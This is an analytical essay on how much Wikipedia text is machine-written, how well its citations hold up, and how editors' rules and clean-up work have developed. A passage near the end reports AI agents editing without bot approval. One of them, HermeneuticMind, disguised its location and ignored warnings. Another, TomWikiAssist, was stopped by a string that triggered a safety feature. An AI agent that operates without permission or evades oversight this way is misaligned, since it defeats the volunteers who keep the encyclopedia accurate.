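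Not every detector is this accurate on Wikipedia's prose. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) reports that one detector wrongly flagged 339 of 2,000 human-written Wikipedia texts, or 16.95%, a much higher rate than on local news stories. Such a detector could flag about 17% of new articles even if none were machine-written. Pangram is unlikely to make this error, since it wrongly flagged none of the old student contributions, but that test doesn't cover people who have since picked up a chatbot's style.

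The share of machine-written text seems very likely to have risen between August 2024 and the end of 2025, given how many more people were using chatbots by then, but these figures don't show that it quadrupled. Brooks and colleagues counted only articles, while Lebleu's figures include drafts, the pages where newcomers prepare an article before an experienced editor reviews it. People who have never read Wikipedia's rules probably paste in chatbot text more often than regular contributors do, and reviewers turn many drafts down. If, for example, Pangram flagged 30% of drafts and 10% of articles, and there were equal numbers of each, the combined figure would be 20%, but the share of articles would only have doubled. Pangram also caught more machine-written text than GPTZero or Binoculars in the test by Russell and colleagues, so some of the increase may be text that the older detectors would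 have missed.

There are two explanations for the fall in early 2026, and Lebleu does not know which is right. One is that rules and removals had begun to discourage people. English Wikipedia now bans adding chatbot-generated text, but Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* dates the guideline to March, so it can have had little effect on pages from the first weeks of the year. Any deterrence that early came from volunteers' deletions and warnings. Chatbots may also have contributed, since Anthropic's Claude sometimes refuses to write a Wikipedia article and cites the encyclopedia's rules.

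The other explanation is that editors moved to newer models whose text Pangram did not yet recognise. If there are no false positives, the flagged share is the true share multiplied by the true positive rate. If the true share stayed the same, a drop from 20% to 15.5% would mean that Pangram's true positive rate fell by more than a fifth, for example from 95% to 74%. That would be a large fall within a few months, but GPTZero's detection rate fell further on the articles that o1-pro wrote to evade detection.

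Pangram could settle much of this by running a later version of its detector on the same pages from both periods. If the newer version also found a fall, deterrence would be the better explanation. If it found many more machine-written pages in the early 2026 group, the fall would not have been real.

### Estimating the share from word counts

*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how often certain words appear across tens of thousands of articles, whereas a detector examines one article at a time. If models use "crucial" and "additionally" more than people do, and both words become more common across the encyclopedia, the size of the increase gives some indication of how much text models have written or edited. This does not require identifying individual machine-written pages, which the method cannot do.

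The researchers estimated *fᵢ\**, how often each word *i* would appear if nobody had used a language model, by averaging its frequency in the 2018, 2019 and 2020 versions of the articles. To measure *rᵢ*, how much a model changes that frequency, they had GPT-4o mini revise the opening sections of Featured Articles, which Wikipedia's editors rate most highly, and compared the word counts before and after. A word that became 50% more common has an *rᵢ* of 0.5.

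If models had revised a share η of all the text, word *i* would appear with frequency

*fᵢ* = *fᵢ\** (1 + η*rᵢ*)

Suppose a word used to appear 200 times per million words, and revision by a model raises that to 300. If it now appears 202 times, the increase is 2 out of a possible 100, so η is 2%. One word proves little, because its frequency could have changed for many other reasons. Huang and colleagues combined many words and chose the η that best fits them all by least squares:

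η = Σᵢ (*fᵢ* − *fᵢ\**) *fᵢ\** *rᵢ* / Σᵢ (*fᵢ\** *rᵢ*)²

Common words that models change a lot have the most influence on the result.

The researchers applied this formula to the versions of articles that were online on January 1 of each year from 2018 to 2025, in eight categories: art, biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics, philosophy, physics and sports. The categories ranged from 31,132 articles in philosophy to 55,121 in computer science. Wikipedia's vocabulary was already changing before ChatGPT, so the formula gives a non-zero result even for years when hardly anyone could have used a model. The researchers therefore preferred sets of words that gave steady results from 2018 to 2022. They fitted a straight line to those years, extended it to 2025, and counted only the amount by which later estimates exceeded the line. In certain categories this excess was about 1%.

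Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate varies with the words and texts used. Because the effect is so small, the estimate also depends heavily on the assumed background trend. If a word appeared 200 times per million and revision would raise that to 300, a rise to just 201 would yield an η of 1%, and a change in fashion could cause that. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may also begin to use its vocabulary in their own writing.

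The estimate also assumes that real editors who use models change a text about as much as GPT-4o mini did when told to revise it. If editors asked only for light corrections that shifted word frequencies half as much, twice as much text would have to be involved to produce the same increase. Editors who delete words found on a published list of suspicious words would also lower the estimate. An η of 1% is best read as the effect that completely revising 1% of the text would have had, not as the share of articles that are machine-written.

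### New articles and the whole encyclopedia

Huang and colleagues' figure is lower than the others mainly because it covers articles of every age. By Wikimedia's count, English Wikipedia grew from 6 million articles in January 2020 to 7 million in May 2025, a net gain of about 15,600 a month. At that pace, roughly 750,000 of the articles online in December 2026, or about one in ten, were created after ChatGPT's release.

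If 5% to 20% of those newer articles were machine-written, they would number about 37,500 to 150,000, or 0.5% to 2% of the edition. The upper end is probably too high because it uses a late-2025 rate that includes drafts, while these articles were created over four years and have survived review. The machine-written share of words is probably also lower than the share of articles, because a new page is usually shorter than one that people have been expanding for fifteen years.

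These sums leave out machine-written passages that editors add to old articles, which could be a large omission. By January 2025, the date of Huang and colleagues' last snapshot, about 390,000 articles, or 5% to 6% of the edition, were newer than ChatGPT. Even if 6% of those were machine-written, they would make up only about 0.3% of all articles. If the word-frequency estimate of 1% is right, and the categories it covers are typical, most of the machine-written text had by then entered through edits to existing pages. The estimate is too uncertain to prove this, but other evidence shows that machine-written text does enter this way. When Wiki Education investigated flags on students' work, some came from machine-written text already in the article the student was improving.

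No detector study has measured this second route. Measuring it would be hard with the available tools, since the ready-made detectors that Quaremba and colleagues tested did poorly on short editing tasks. The best measurements are therefore of new pages, which make up a small part of the dump a developer downloads.

### Comparison with the rest of the web

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026, Pew Research Center scored almost half a million English-language pages that Common Crawl had collected over five years. It used Open Pangram, a freely available detector related to the one Lebleu used. Of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of machine authorship. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages and slightly fewer .org pages from before ChatGPT's release, which gives an idea of its false positive rate.

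The 10% covers both old and new pages, so it should be compared with the estimates above for all of Wikipedia, which run from 0.5% to 2%. Pew found signs of machine authorship in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the marketing firm Graphite ran three detectors on articles and list-style pieces only, and found that since early 2025 about half of new ones have been primarily machine-written. The share for new Wikipedia articles and drafts, 15% to 20%, is well below both figures.

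Wikipedia isn't unusual among non-commercial sites, though. In Pew's samples from 2026, about 9% of .com pages showed signs of machine authorship, compared with 4.6% of .org pages and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages. But institutional publishers can have high rates too. Brooks and colleagues ran GPTZero on press releases from United Nations country offices and found it rated 20% of those from 2024 as more likely than not machine-written, up from 1.6% in 2022. Some of that may be translation into English.

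Pew's 10% is the raw rate of flags, uncorrected for the detector's mistakes. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), including Peskoff from the 2024 Wikipedia study, corrected their own estimates for such mistakes. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, ran Open Pangram on all of them and Binoculars on the English ones, and estimated error rates separately by language, type of site and length of text. They estimated that in August 2026, about 24% of pages across all languages and 32.8% of English pages contained machine-generated or machine-edited text.

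Missed pages alone cannot explain the gap between 10% and 32.8%. Pew's count would fit the higher estimate only if Open Pangram, with a false positive rate of 1%, caught just 28% of machine-written pages. The two studies probably define machine-written text differently, with Visokay and colleagues including pages that a model had only edited. A broader definition would raise the figures for Wikipedia too, since correcting grammar and smoothing sentences are among the most common uses of chatbots.

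Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. The most prominent group consists of several hundred domains, including Wikimedia's, and 11.6% of its pages contained machine-generated or machine-edited text. In the least prominent group, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5% of pages did.

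## Whether the citations support the text

A detector can suggest that a model wrote an article, but it doesn't measure the article's accuracy. Wikipedia's own test is verifiability, which readers can apply by looking for each claim in the cited sources. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) provides the main evidence on how machine-written articles do on this test.

### The audit

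In the first half of 2025, two staff members, Brianda Felix and Ian Ramjohn, kept finding signs of chatbot use in participants' articles, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. They worried more about the content than the style, which other editors could fix. Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, listed the 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 and ran them through Pangram, which flagged 178, or 5.8%. None of the flagged articles predated ChatGPT's release, and the share flagged rose from term to term afterwards. About half the staff spent a month that summer checking the 178 articles against their sources.

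They found invented sources in only 7% of the articles (about 12), far fewer than they had expected. The rest cited real publications on relevant subjects. But more than two-thirds of the articles failed verification because they cited sources for claims that those sources did not contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed in this way.

Wiki Education staff moved the more recent articles back to sandboxes, the pages where participants practise and write drafts. They cut others down to a few sentences and proposed the worst for deletion. Any editor can cancel such a proposal, and other editors cancelled several, even where staff considered an article's content entirely made up. The clean-up probably took staff far longer than it took participants to write the articles.

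### Invented and mismatched sources

An editor can expose an invented source by searching for its title, and software can look up thousands of book and journal identifiers at once, but a fake citation can still go unchecked. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* (2024) describes a Wikipedia article of more than 2,000 words on Amberlihisar, an invented Ottoman fortress in Trabzon. The article named an architect and covered several sieges and the repairs after a Russian bombardment, all with well-formatted references to works that didn't exist. Lebleu of WikiProject AI Cleanup told 404 Media that fake citations might go unnoticed for months.

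A real source that doesn't contain the claim is harder to catch, because the link works and the title fits the subject. An editor has to read the source, which may be a long book or a paywalled article, to confirm that the claim isn't in it. Most of the text Wiki Education removed had looked acceptable on a quick reading.

Checking every reference this way isn't feasible. Students added 49,500 references to Wikipedia in one term, according to Wiki Education's *Reflecting on the Fall 2025 term for the Wikipedia Student Program*. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 8,250 hours, or about a year of full-time work for four people.

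Software may eventually do some of this. 林承志 (2026) reports in *維基百科志工清理AI文章*, a Taiwanese news article, that one volunteer has built an AI tool that compares claims with their sources, but Lebleu says it still makes mistakes. Checking is difficult partly because the support for a claim is often scattered through a source. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, tested how well search programs find this support. When a single sentence supported the claim, one of the best programs ranked it among its top five results 92% of the time. When the support was spread over three sentences, the program's top five contained only 66% of them. A checking tool that misses scattered evidence will report some well-sourced claims as unsupported.

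Mismatched citations probably arise because a model can learn which publications usually accompany a subject without learning what each one contains. A chatbot working from memory produces the claim and the reference together, whereas a careful person reads a source and then summarises it. Mismatches appear to persist even with web search, which lets a model read a page before citing it. In September 2026, Ross told a Wiki Education panel that current models can get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but that connecting a particular claim to a particular source is where they usually fail.

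A claim that fails verification may still be true, because the model may have learned it from another text and attached the wrong reference. The two-thirds figure is therefore not an error rate, and the audit doesn't provide one. Wikipedia's editors can remove the claim whether or not it is true, because readers can't confirm it. Its truth matters more for a model that trains on the article. Programs that clean a dump usually strip out the footnotes, so false statements harm that model but wrong references don't.

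### The beetle article

The Wikipedia article on *Estola albosignata*, a longhorn beetle from Brazil, once had machine-written paragraphs that cited one source in German and another in French. Both sources were real but off-topic. The French one, a journal article, was about a species of crab and never mentioned the beetle.

An editor who only checked that the French article existed would have found nothing wrong, and one who opened it but couldn't read French might still have missed the problem. Lebleu told 404 Media that foreign-language sources make mismatches harder to notice. In this case, an editor could have searched the article for "Estola" and found nothing, since scientific names are the same in every language, but most claims don't contain such a distinctive word.

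A sentence can fail verification and still be correct. If the machine-written text had said that the beetle's larvae bore into wood, the claim could well be true, since the larvae of most longhorn beetles do. But the cited paper is about a crab, so it would not support it.

Lebleu chose this case because it is striking, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. The fault also occurs outside text that a chatbot writes from scratch. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports machine translations that cited completely unrelated material.

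### How often human-written claims fail

Wiki Education's staff did not check the 2,900 articles that Pangram had classified as human-written. People also cite sources that don't support what they write, so the audit alone can't show that the flagged articles were worse than the others.

Researchers were trying to fix weak citations on Wikipedia before ChatGPT existed. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (2022) presents SIDE, a program that looks for them and suggests replacements. In one test, people compared citations that SIDE rated as likely to fail with its suggested replacements, without knowing which was which. They preferred the source already on Wikipedia in only 16% of cases. Because the test used only citations with poor ratings, it shows that citations could be bad before ChatGPT, but not how often they were.

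Walden and colleagues come closer to a base rate. They split the sentences of 1,485 English Wikipedia biographies into single factual statements. People presumably wrote most of the text in these biographies. For each statement that cited a freely accessible web page, GPT-4o-mini scored how well the page supported it, from −1 (contradicts it) to 1 (fully supports it). In the main text of the articles, 26.5% of these statements scored 0 or below.

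That figure could be too high, because a sentence may cite both a web page and a printed book, and the book may contain what the web page lacks. It could also be too low for Wikipedia as a whole. Walden and colleagues chose biographies because they tend to state simple, uncontroversial facts, and they suspect that support would be weaker if they counted every sentence that ought to have a citation. The researchers themselves often disagreed about whether a source supported a statement. When they scored 160 statements, their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

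The 26.5% figure isn't comparable with the audit's two-thirds, because the first is a share of statements and the second is a share of articles. If each statement independently had a 26.5% chance of being unsupported, an article with ten cited statements would have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. Failures tend to cluster, which lowers that number, but most human-written articles would probably still fail if one bad citation were enough. The same problem applies to the account of Oliver Wunsch, an art historian at Boston College, who told the Wiki Education panel that every flagged text in his courses had failed verification somewhere. Many unflagged texts might have failed too if he had checked them as closely.

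The stronger finding is that nearly every cited sentence failed verification in most of the flagged articles. Walden's rate counts statements rather than sentences, and a sentence often contains several. If each sentence had three independent statements, Walden's rate would leave about 60% of sentences with something unsupported, or fewer if unsupported statements tend to occur in the same sentences. "Nearly every" is well above 60%, so machine-written articles from this period probably had much worse citations than ordinary ones, although nobody has measured the difference with the same reviewers and rules.

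The reviewers also knew that Pangram had flagged everything they were reading, which may have made them stricter. The report gives no count of the sentences they checked and no rule for deciding when a whole article failed. A better test would mix flagged and unflagged articles from the same courses and hide the detector's results from the reviewers.

Most of the contributors were students, new to Wikipedia and writing for a course. Wiki Education thinks longtime editors are unlikely to paste in chatbot text without checking it. But students have training and an instructor, unlike most newcomers, so other beginners could easily do worse. The group is also large enough to matter in its own right. Wiki Education says its programmes bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia.

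The audit also covers only text that Pangram flagged as machine-generated. If someone read the sources and rewrote a chatbot's draft to match them, Pangram might have missed the text, and the citations might support it. The findings apply best to text that people pasted in with little or no change from chatbots available up to mid-2025.

### Alerts since autumn 2025

From the autumn 2025 term, Wiki Education ran participants' edits through Pangram almost as soon as they made them. When Pangram flags an edit, Wiki Education's course software emails the participant and notifies staff. Bibliographies and outlines caused false alarms at first, so staff turned off the emails for those exercises and changed the software to send Pangram only the prose.

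The system produced 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025. Of these, 314 (22%) were for live articles, and most of the others came from early exercises in sandboxes. Of the 6,357 new editors that autumn, 3% set off more than one alert. About 5% of participants added flagged text to a live article, compared with the 25% that Wiki Education had expected from the earlier trend. Staff, instructors, other Wikipedia editors or the participants themselves then removed the flagged text.

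In 2026, staff asked participants to confirm each claim in a flagged passage by quoting the source paragraph it summarised, and let them restore the text if they could. Many instructors who tried to verify their students' flagged work, often after the students had sworn they wrote it, came to share the staff's view of chatbot text.

Francesco Salvi and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, Robert Cummings of the University of Mississippi, and Ross analysed the student programme's contributions term by term. The flagged share was near zero until ChatGPT's release, peaked in spring 2025, and fell to just above 10% after the alerts and new training began. The latest figure is higher than the 5% for live articles, probably because it includes sandboxes, where most flags occur.

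Wiki Education credits its interventions for the drop, and the timing supports this. The flagged share of new English Wikipedia pages in general was still high at the end of 2025, so the students were not obviously following a wider decline. But there was no comparison group of classes without alerts, and students who know that software is checking their work have a reason to disguise machine-written text. The organisation says it has no good way to assess how much of this text Pangram misses. Its follow-up report gives no new count of failed citations, so it is unclear how much the sourcing of students' articles has improved.

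A new class exercise could supply some of that evidence. Students will check whether the cited sources support text that earlier participants added and Pangram flagged. If Wiki Education recorded the results and included some unflagged passages, it would have the human baseline that its audit lacked.

### Machine-written sources

A person can write every word of an article, cite a source for every claim, and still bring a model's mistakes into Wikipedia if a model wrote the source. Pangram should not flag the human-written text, and the article would pass a verification check because its claims are in the source. An editor would have to ask whether the source itself is reliable.

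The French technology news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely machine-written. More than 30,000 Wikipedia references lead to 2,187 of them, or about one in nine, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), from a French scientific information service. Wiki Education's students added more references than that in a single term, so these sites must account for a tiny fraction of Wikipedia's sources, although the count covers only the French-language news sites that Next had found. Some of the references may point to pages that people wrote before a site switched to generated text, and chatbots or advertisers may have supplied others.

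Editors who use a chatbot to look for sources are likely to come across more machine-written pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined the pages that AI search engines cite and found that 27.8% of those cited by Microsoft's Copilot were machine-written, as judged by Pangram. At that rate, a list of five sources would include at least one machine-written page about 80% of the time, if the sources were independent. Wikipedia editors' requests may differ from the study's queries, so their rate could be higher or lower.

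Blocking the 35 domains with the most machine-written pages would exclude only about a quarter of the machine-written pages in the sample. Two-thirds of the 1,754 domains with any such page had just one. Editors therefore can't rely on a list of bad sites and have to assess unfamiliar pages individually.

This complicates Wiki Education's advice to its participants, which is to use chatbots only for research and feedback, if at all, and not for writing. In autumn 2025, students in seven classes filled in an anonymous survey when they used AI tools. In 87% of the 102 responses, students called the tools helpful, and finding sources was one of the uses they rated highly. None reported using them to draft text. Writing without a chatbot prevents the mismatches in the audit, because the student reads the source first, but it offers less protection when the source is itself machine-written. Wunsch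 has also noticed that chatbots tend to suggest free web pages over books and paywalled scholarship, which steers students towards the part of the literature where generated pages are most common.

A machine-written source may repeat a claim its model learned from Wikipedia. If an editor then cites that source for the same claim, the claim appears to have independent support when it has none. The editor's paraphrase also hides where the information came from, so a developer who used a detector to clean training data could remove the machine-written page but keep the Wikipedia sentence based on it.

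## Editors' rules and the work of removal

On December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, longtime editor Richard Knipel used it to draft a new Wikipedia article, "Artwork title". Another editor tried the chatbot and got a decent overview of "weaponized incompetence", but the citations were invented.

Wikipedia had no rule on language models at the time. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, a page where volunteers list the site's provisions on AI, explains that existing policies covered many of the problems. Under the verifiability policy, any editor could remove a claim that its source didn't support, whoever had written it. But someone had to check the source first, and checking an article can take hours, while a chatbot can write one in a minute. Most of the rules that English Wikipedia's editors have adopted since August 2025 let them remove machine-written text with less checking.

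### Why broad proposals failed

Volunteers started drafting a general policy on language models in 2023, but no draft won enough support. Some editors wanted a ban, and others thought a ban was too harsh given how much time the tools saved them. Ilyas Lebleu of WikiProject AI Cleanup, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, later said contributors had agreed on the need for change but not on how to carry it out. Contributors found the drafts too vague or too rigid, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026).

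Wikipedia's process for making rules makes long drafts hard to pass. Editors hold a request for comment, an open discussion in which anyone can support or oppose a proposal, and a bare majority isn't normally enough to pass it. If a draft has ten provisions and a random 5% of editors cannot accept each one, about 40% of editors (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will object to something in the draft, even though each provision has 95% support by itself.

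Both rules that passed in 2025 were narrow. One let administrators quickly delete a particular kind of page, and the other consisted of a single point about new articles.

### Speedy deletion under G15

Many editors were already hostile to machine-written text by the summer of 2025. In June, the Wikimedia Foundation planned a trial of AI-generated summaries at the top of articles. One editor called it a "ghastly idea", and others feared that readers would lose trust in the site. The Foundation's web team suspended the trial that month after the backlash, as Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) recall in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, a news round-up in *The Signpost*.

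Two months later, English Wikipedia adopted a rule for the speedy deletion of machine-written pages. An ordinary deletion requires a seven-day discussion, but speedy deletion lets an administrator skip the discussion in clear-cut cases such as vandalism or pure advertising. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported the new criterion, G15, in August 2025. During the discussion that led to it, one editor who reviewed new articles complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

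G15 applies to pages that a language model generated and that nobody reasonably reviewed. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing describes its evidence as limited to three indicators, chosen because they leave the least room for dispute:

- text that the chatbot addressed to its user, for instance a line that presents the finished article or a remark about when its training ended;
- citations to works that don't exist;
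- citations to real works that have nothing to do with the subject. The example in Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* is beetle research cited in an article on computer science.

Any one of these signs is enough to justify deletion. Under the deletion policy, inflated language, frequent use of certain words and odd punctuation should not be the sole basis for a decision, according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, a 2025 article in The Verge.

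This rule largely spares administrators from having to tell human prose from machine prose, because the leftover phrase or fake reference shows that whoever posted the page hadn't read it properly. But the rule misses a great deal because it relies on such signs. Wiki Education's staff found invented sources in only 7% of the flagged articles they audited. Far more often, the source was real and on the right subject but didn't contain the claim, and that fault doesn't qualify a page for deletion under G15.

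Lebleu called speedy deletion a band-aid at the time. Suspect pages that didn't meet the criterion still went to an ordinary discussion and could stay online for a week while editors discussed them.

### From one sentence to a general ban

On November 24, 2025, editors adopted a two-sentence guideline on language models. According to the guideline, the models can be useful but are not good at creating entirely new articles, and editors should not use them to generate new articles "from scratch". Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, reproduced the full text.

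The guideline did not cover paragraphs added to existing articles, which may be how most machine-written text gets into Wikipedia. A more detailed replacement failed to pass, but the person who closed the discussion recorded a consensus for better guidelines in the same spirit. Lebleu and others, including an editor called Kowal2701, then worked on a new draft with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup.

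Meanwhile, administrators' workload was growing. Bri, Soni and HaeB (2025) reported in *Board shuffles, LLM blocks increase, IPs are going away* that the number of edits by accounts blocked for using language models was doubling about every 100 days, a rate that would increase it more than twelvefold in a year. Some of the increase could reflect administrators' greater willingness to block people, and not every edit by a blocked account is machine-written. When one reader asked which policy justified the blocks, other editors could suggest only G15, which is about deleting pages, and the general rules against disruptive or incompetent editing.

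The new guideline passed on March 20, 2026. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* gives the vote as 40 to 2, while an editor commenting on Bayer's *Proposed tagging system for AI involvement* (2026) put it at 45 to 2. The guideline prohibits "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions.

Editors may have a model suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, but they must review the suggestions before using any, and the model must not add content. Read literally, this exception doesn't let anyone run another contributor's paragraph through a chatbot to improve the style. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models originally allowed "refinements", which could include a good deal of rewriting. By April the wording had changed to "basic copyedits", and the guideline also named Grammarly alongside ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and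 DeepSeek, so it applies to a writing aid that many people may not think of as a language model.

Editors may also use a model to translate an article from another language edition into English, if they follow separate guidance on translation. The ban concerns article content, so it doesn't stop people from using a chatbot to look for sources or spot errors.

Other rules cover some of what the guideline leaves out. By November 2025, English Wikipedia had rules against citing AI-generated content and against images made entirely by AI. Editors could strike out or collapse talk-page comments that were obviously written by a model. Administrators were likely to reject a blocked user's appeal without much discussion if it looked machine-written.

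The March guideline passed even though it covers much more than the 2025 rules. It was short, and its two exceptions protected uses that earlier opponents of a ban had wanted to keep. Opinion had also changed. Lebleu told 404 Media that "holdouts of cautious optimism" had turned to "genuine worry" as mounting reports about language models overwhelmed editors.

The editors who voted nearly all agreed, 40 to 2, but they were a few dozen of the many thousands who edit the site, and they may have been the ones most tired of cleaning up machine-generated text. Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, welcomed the rule as simple and clear, while the veteran editor David Lovett thought it wasn't strict enough, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026).

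### Other language editions

German Wikipedia banned machine-written articles a month before the English edition did. Almost two-thirds of participants voted for the new rules in February 2026, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The exceptions are machine translation, AI-assisted error detection and research. The two bans are similar in practice, but about a third of participants opposed the German one, compared with about 5% for the English one.

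Several other editions have their own pages of rules. *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check*, a design task on the Foundation's software tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, links to eight: English, Persian, Chinese, Russian, Ukrainian, Azerbaijani, Spanish and Vietnamese. The Ukrainian, Chinese, Spanish and Vietnamese pages have nearly the same title as the English guideline and may be modeled on it. The Azerbaijani page has a broader title, on the use of artificial intelligence. The list omits the German rules and may omit others, but only a small fraction of Wikipedia's editions are known to have rules.

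Enforcing a ban also takes people, and only administrators can delete pages. In April 2026, English Wikipedia had a record low of 411 active administrators, one for every 17,000 articles. Serbian Wikipedia had 10 for more than 704,000 articles, or one for every 70,000. Even under identical rules, each Serbian administrator would have four times as many articles to look after.

### The case for looser rules

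Ahamed, Wang and Matthews argue in a May 2026 paper, which Bayer reviews, that Wikipedia cannot enforce a ban because AI use is already common and hard to detect. They would rather have editors label what a model did. Wikipedia's software can already attach tags to an edit, and the researchers propose new ones for text, checking, metadata and media. The text tags would range from light polishing to heavy drafting. Each tag would appear in the page's revision history, and other programs could read it.

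Developers preparing training data could use labels like these to trace and exclude machine-written passages without relying on a detector. But it is difficult to get people to apply the labels honestly. The researchers observe that editors often hide their use of automated tools to avoid blame for the errors. Since March 2026, an editor who tags a paragraph as machine-written also admits to breaking a guideline.

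Bayer notes that the source the researchers cite for the difficulty of detecting machine-generated text dates from 2020, before today's models and detectors. A commenter on the review objected more broadly that Wikipedia also forbids undisclosed paid editing, which it can't stop entirely either. Bayer agreed that a rule can be useful without being perfectly enforceable. A ban lets an editor remove a machine-written paragraph without first proving it false, which saves time even if most offenders aren't caught.

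Some evidence suggests that supervised use does little harm. Corrale de Matos and colleagues randomly assigned 36 Brazilian audiology students to edit Wikipedia with or without ChatGPT. Twenty expert reviewers then rated the texts blind on a four-point scale. Language scores improved by 0.68 points with ChatGPT and 0.28 without it. The trial found no significant difference in content or references, although the ChatGPT group's references tended to score slightly lower. One reader called this a win-win, but the researchers worry that polished language can take the place of a real contribution.

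The trial is too small to settle the question. Reviewers saw only 15 texts from each group, and the researchers had excluded texts of unusual length. A few badly sourced articles could cause most of the harm on Wikipedia, and a sample of 15 could easily miss them.

Descartes is a clearer example of a useful tool. The model suggests short descriptions, the phrases that identify an article's subject in Wikipedia's mobile app. In a test covering 12 languages, 375 editors chose whether to use its suggestions on more than 3,900 articles. In the developers' evaluation, 90% of the accepted descriptions scored at least 3 out of 5, about as well as human ones. But these descriptions are only a few words long, so editors can check them much faster than six paragraphs with twenty references.

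A ban is also harder on some contributors than others. One volunteer commenting on the Foundation's design task wrote that a fair amount of language-model use on English Wikipedia comes from people who aren't confident writing in English. The copyediting exception helps them only if they can write a first draft themselves.

### Wrongful accusations

The guideline protects people whose prose resembles a chatbot's by requiring more than stylistic signs to justify sanctions. Editors should also consider whether the text complies with content policies and look at the person's recent edits. This protection applies only to sanctions, and doesn't prevent someone from questioning an editor or removing a paragraph on weaker grounds.

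An editor with 16 years' experience described such a dispute in *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion on a forum for people who run online communities. The editor denied adding machine-written text to an article and filed complaints with English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which handles serious disputes, and with the Foundation, but neither had upheld them. In another case, about an article on Fern Cave, a site of cultural importance to the Modoc people of California, the author had to deny four times that they had used AI. By this account, the accuser had hidden zero-size text in a message as a trap for anyone who pasted it into a chatbot to write a reply, but the author didn't fall into it.

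The same post mentions reports that several contributors left German Wikipedia after unfair accusations. These are one person's accounts of disputes they have a stake in, and they don't show how common false accusations are. Still, the accused have few ways to clear themselves. A revision history showing an article built up over several hours is fairly good evidence of human work, but someone who writes in a word processor and pastes in the finished text has no such record on Wikipedia.

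### TomWikiAssist

In early March 2026, editors found that an AI agent was operating an account called TomWikiAssist. An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. According to *TomWikiAssist*, an article in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about Wikipedia, someone had built the agent from Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw, a program for running such agents. Its articles included "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight". According to the agent's blog, which Gizmodo describes, the operator told the agent to edit Wikipedia, but the agent chose the articles itself.

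Volunteers who review new pages recognised the prose as machine-written and flagged it on March 6. When they raised this with the agent, it replied that it was an AI and added a notice to its user page. One editor then posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped replying. Another editor blocked the account because bots need approval before they edit and the guideline at the time barred machine-written new articles.

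Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page. Several days later, the editor who had imposed the block asked there what the agent was for. It gave a long answer that included the name of its supposed operator. This time the string of characters had no effect, apparently because the operator had since changed the code. The agent then posted a complaint accusing an editor of incivility and harassment, and administrators removed its access to the talk page too. Afterward, it published blog posts about the episode in which it called the block itself fair.

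The case exposed a weakness in the rules on automation, which editors had written for bots that make thousands of changes at high speed. An agent can work at a human pace, and reviewers caught TomWikiAssist because of its prose. On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had used home internet connections to disguise its location and had ignored warnings. Lebleu expressed concern to Adair about scale, because an agent can run day and night and do more damage than a person with a chatbot.

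The new guideline passed the day after the second report. Editors had been discussing a replacement for the short guideline since December, though a few may have voted for the new one because of the agents.

### A suspect article in clean-up

WikiProject AI Cleanup has coordinated much of the removal work since 2023. One of its founders told 404 Media that it began after a few editors noticed unnatural writing with clear signs of being machine-generated. To illustrate its methods, suppose a new account posts a long chatbot-written article about a nineteenth-century canal engineer.

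An editor who pastes chatbot text may see a warning before publishing. Chatbot websites attach hidden metadata to text that people copy from them. Text from Gemini, for example, carries an attribute called "data-sourcepos", according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Identify pastes from popular LLMs*. Wikipedia's visual editor, which works much like a word processor, now checks pasted text for this metadata and offers to remove the text. The Foundation switched this feature on for English Wikipedia on September 24, 2026, and for all other editions on October 8.

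The developers expected the warning to miss some text because chatbot companies keep changing the metadata. Volunteers who tried an early version found that it recognised text they selected and copied by hand from Claude or Gemini, but missed text pasted from the clipboard in the usual way on a phone, and text from the copy buttons in Claude and ChatGPT. The developers may have fixed these faults before release. Passing the text through a plain-text program would still remove the metadata.

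A warning doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule, since the pasted text could be the person's own writing after a permitted copyedit. The person can choose to keep the text. The developers wanted the feature to inform well-meaning newcomers and to show experienced editors which changes to look at.

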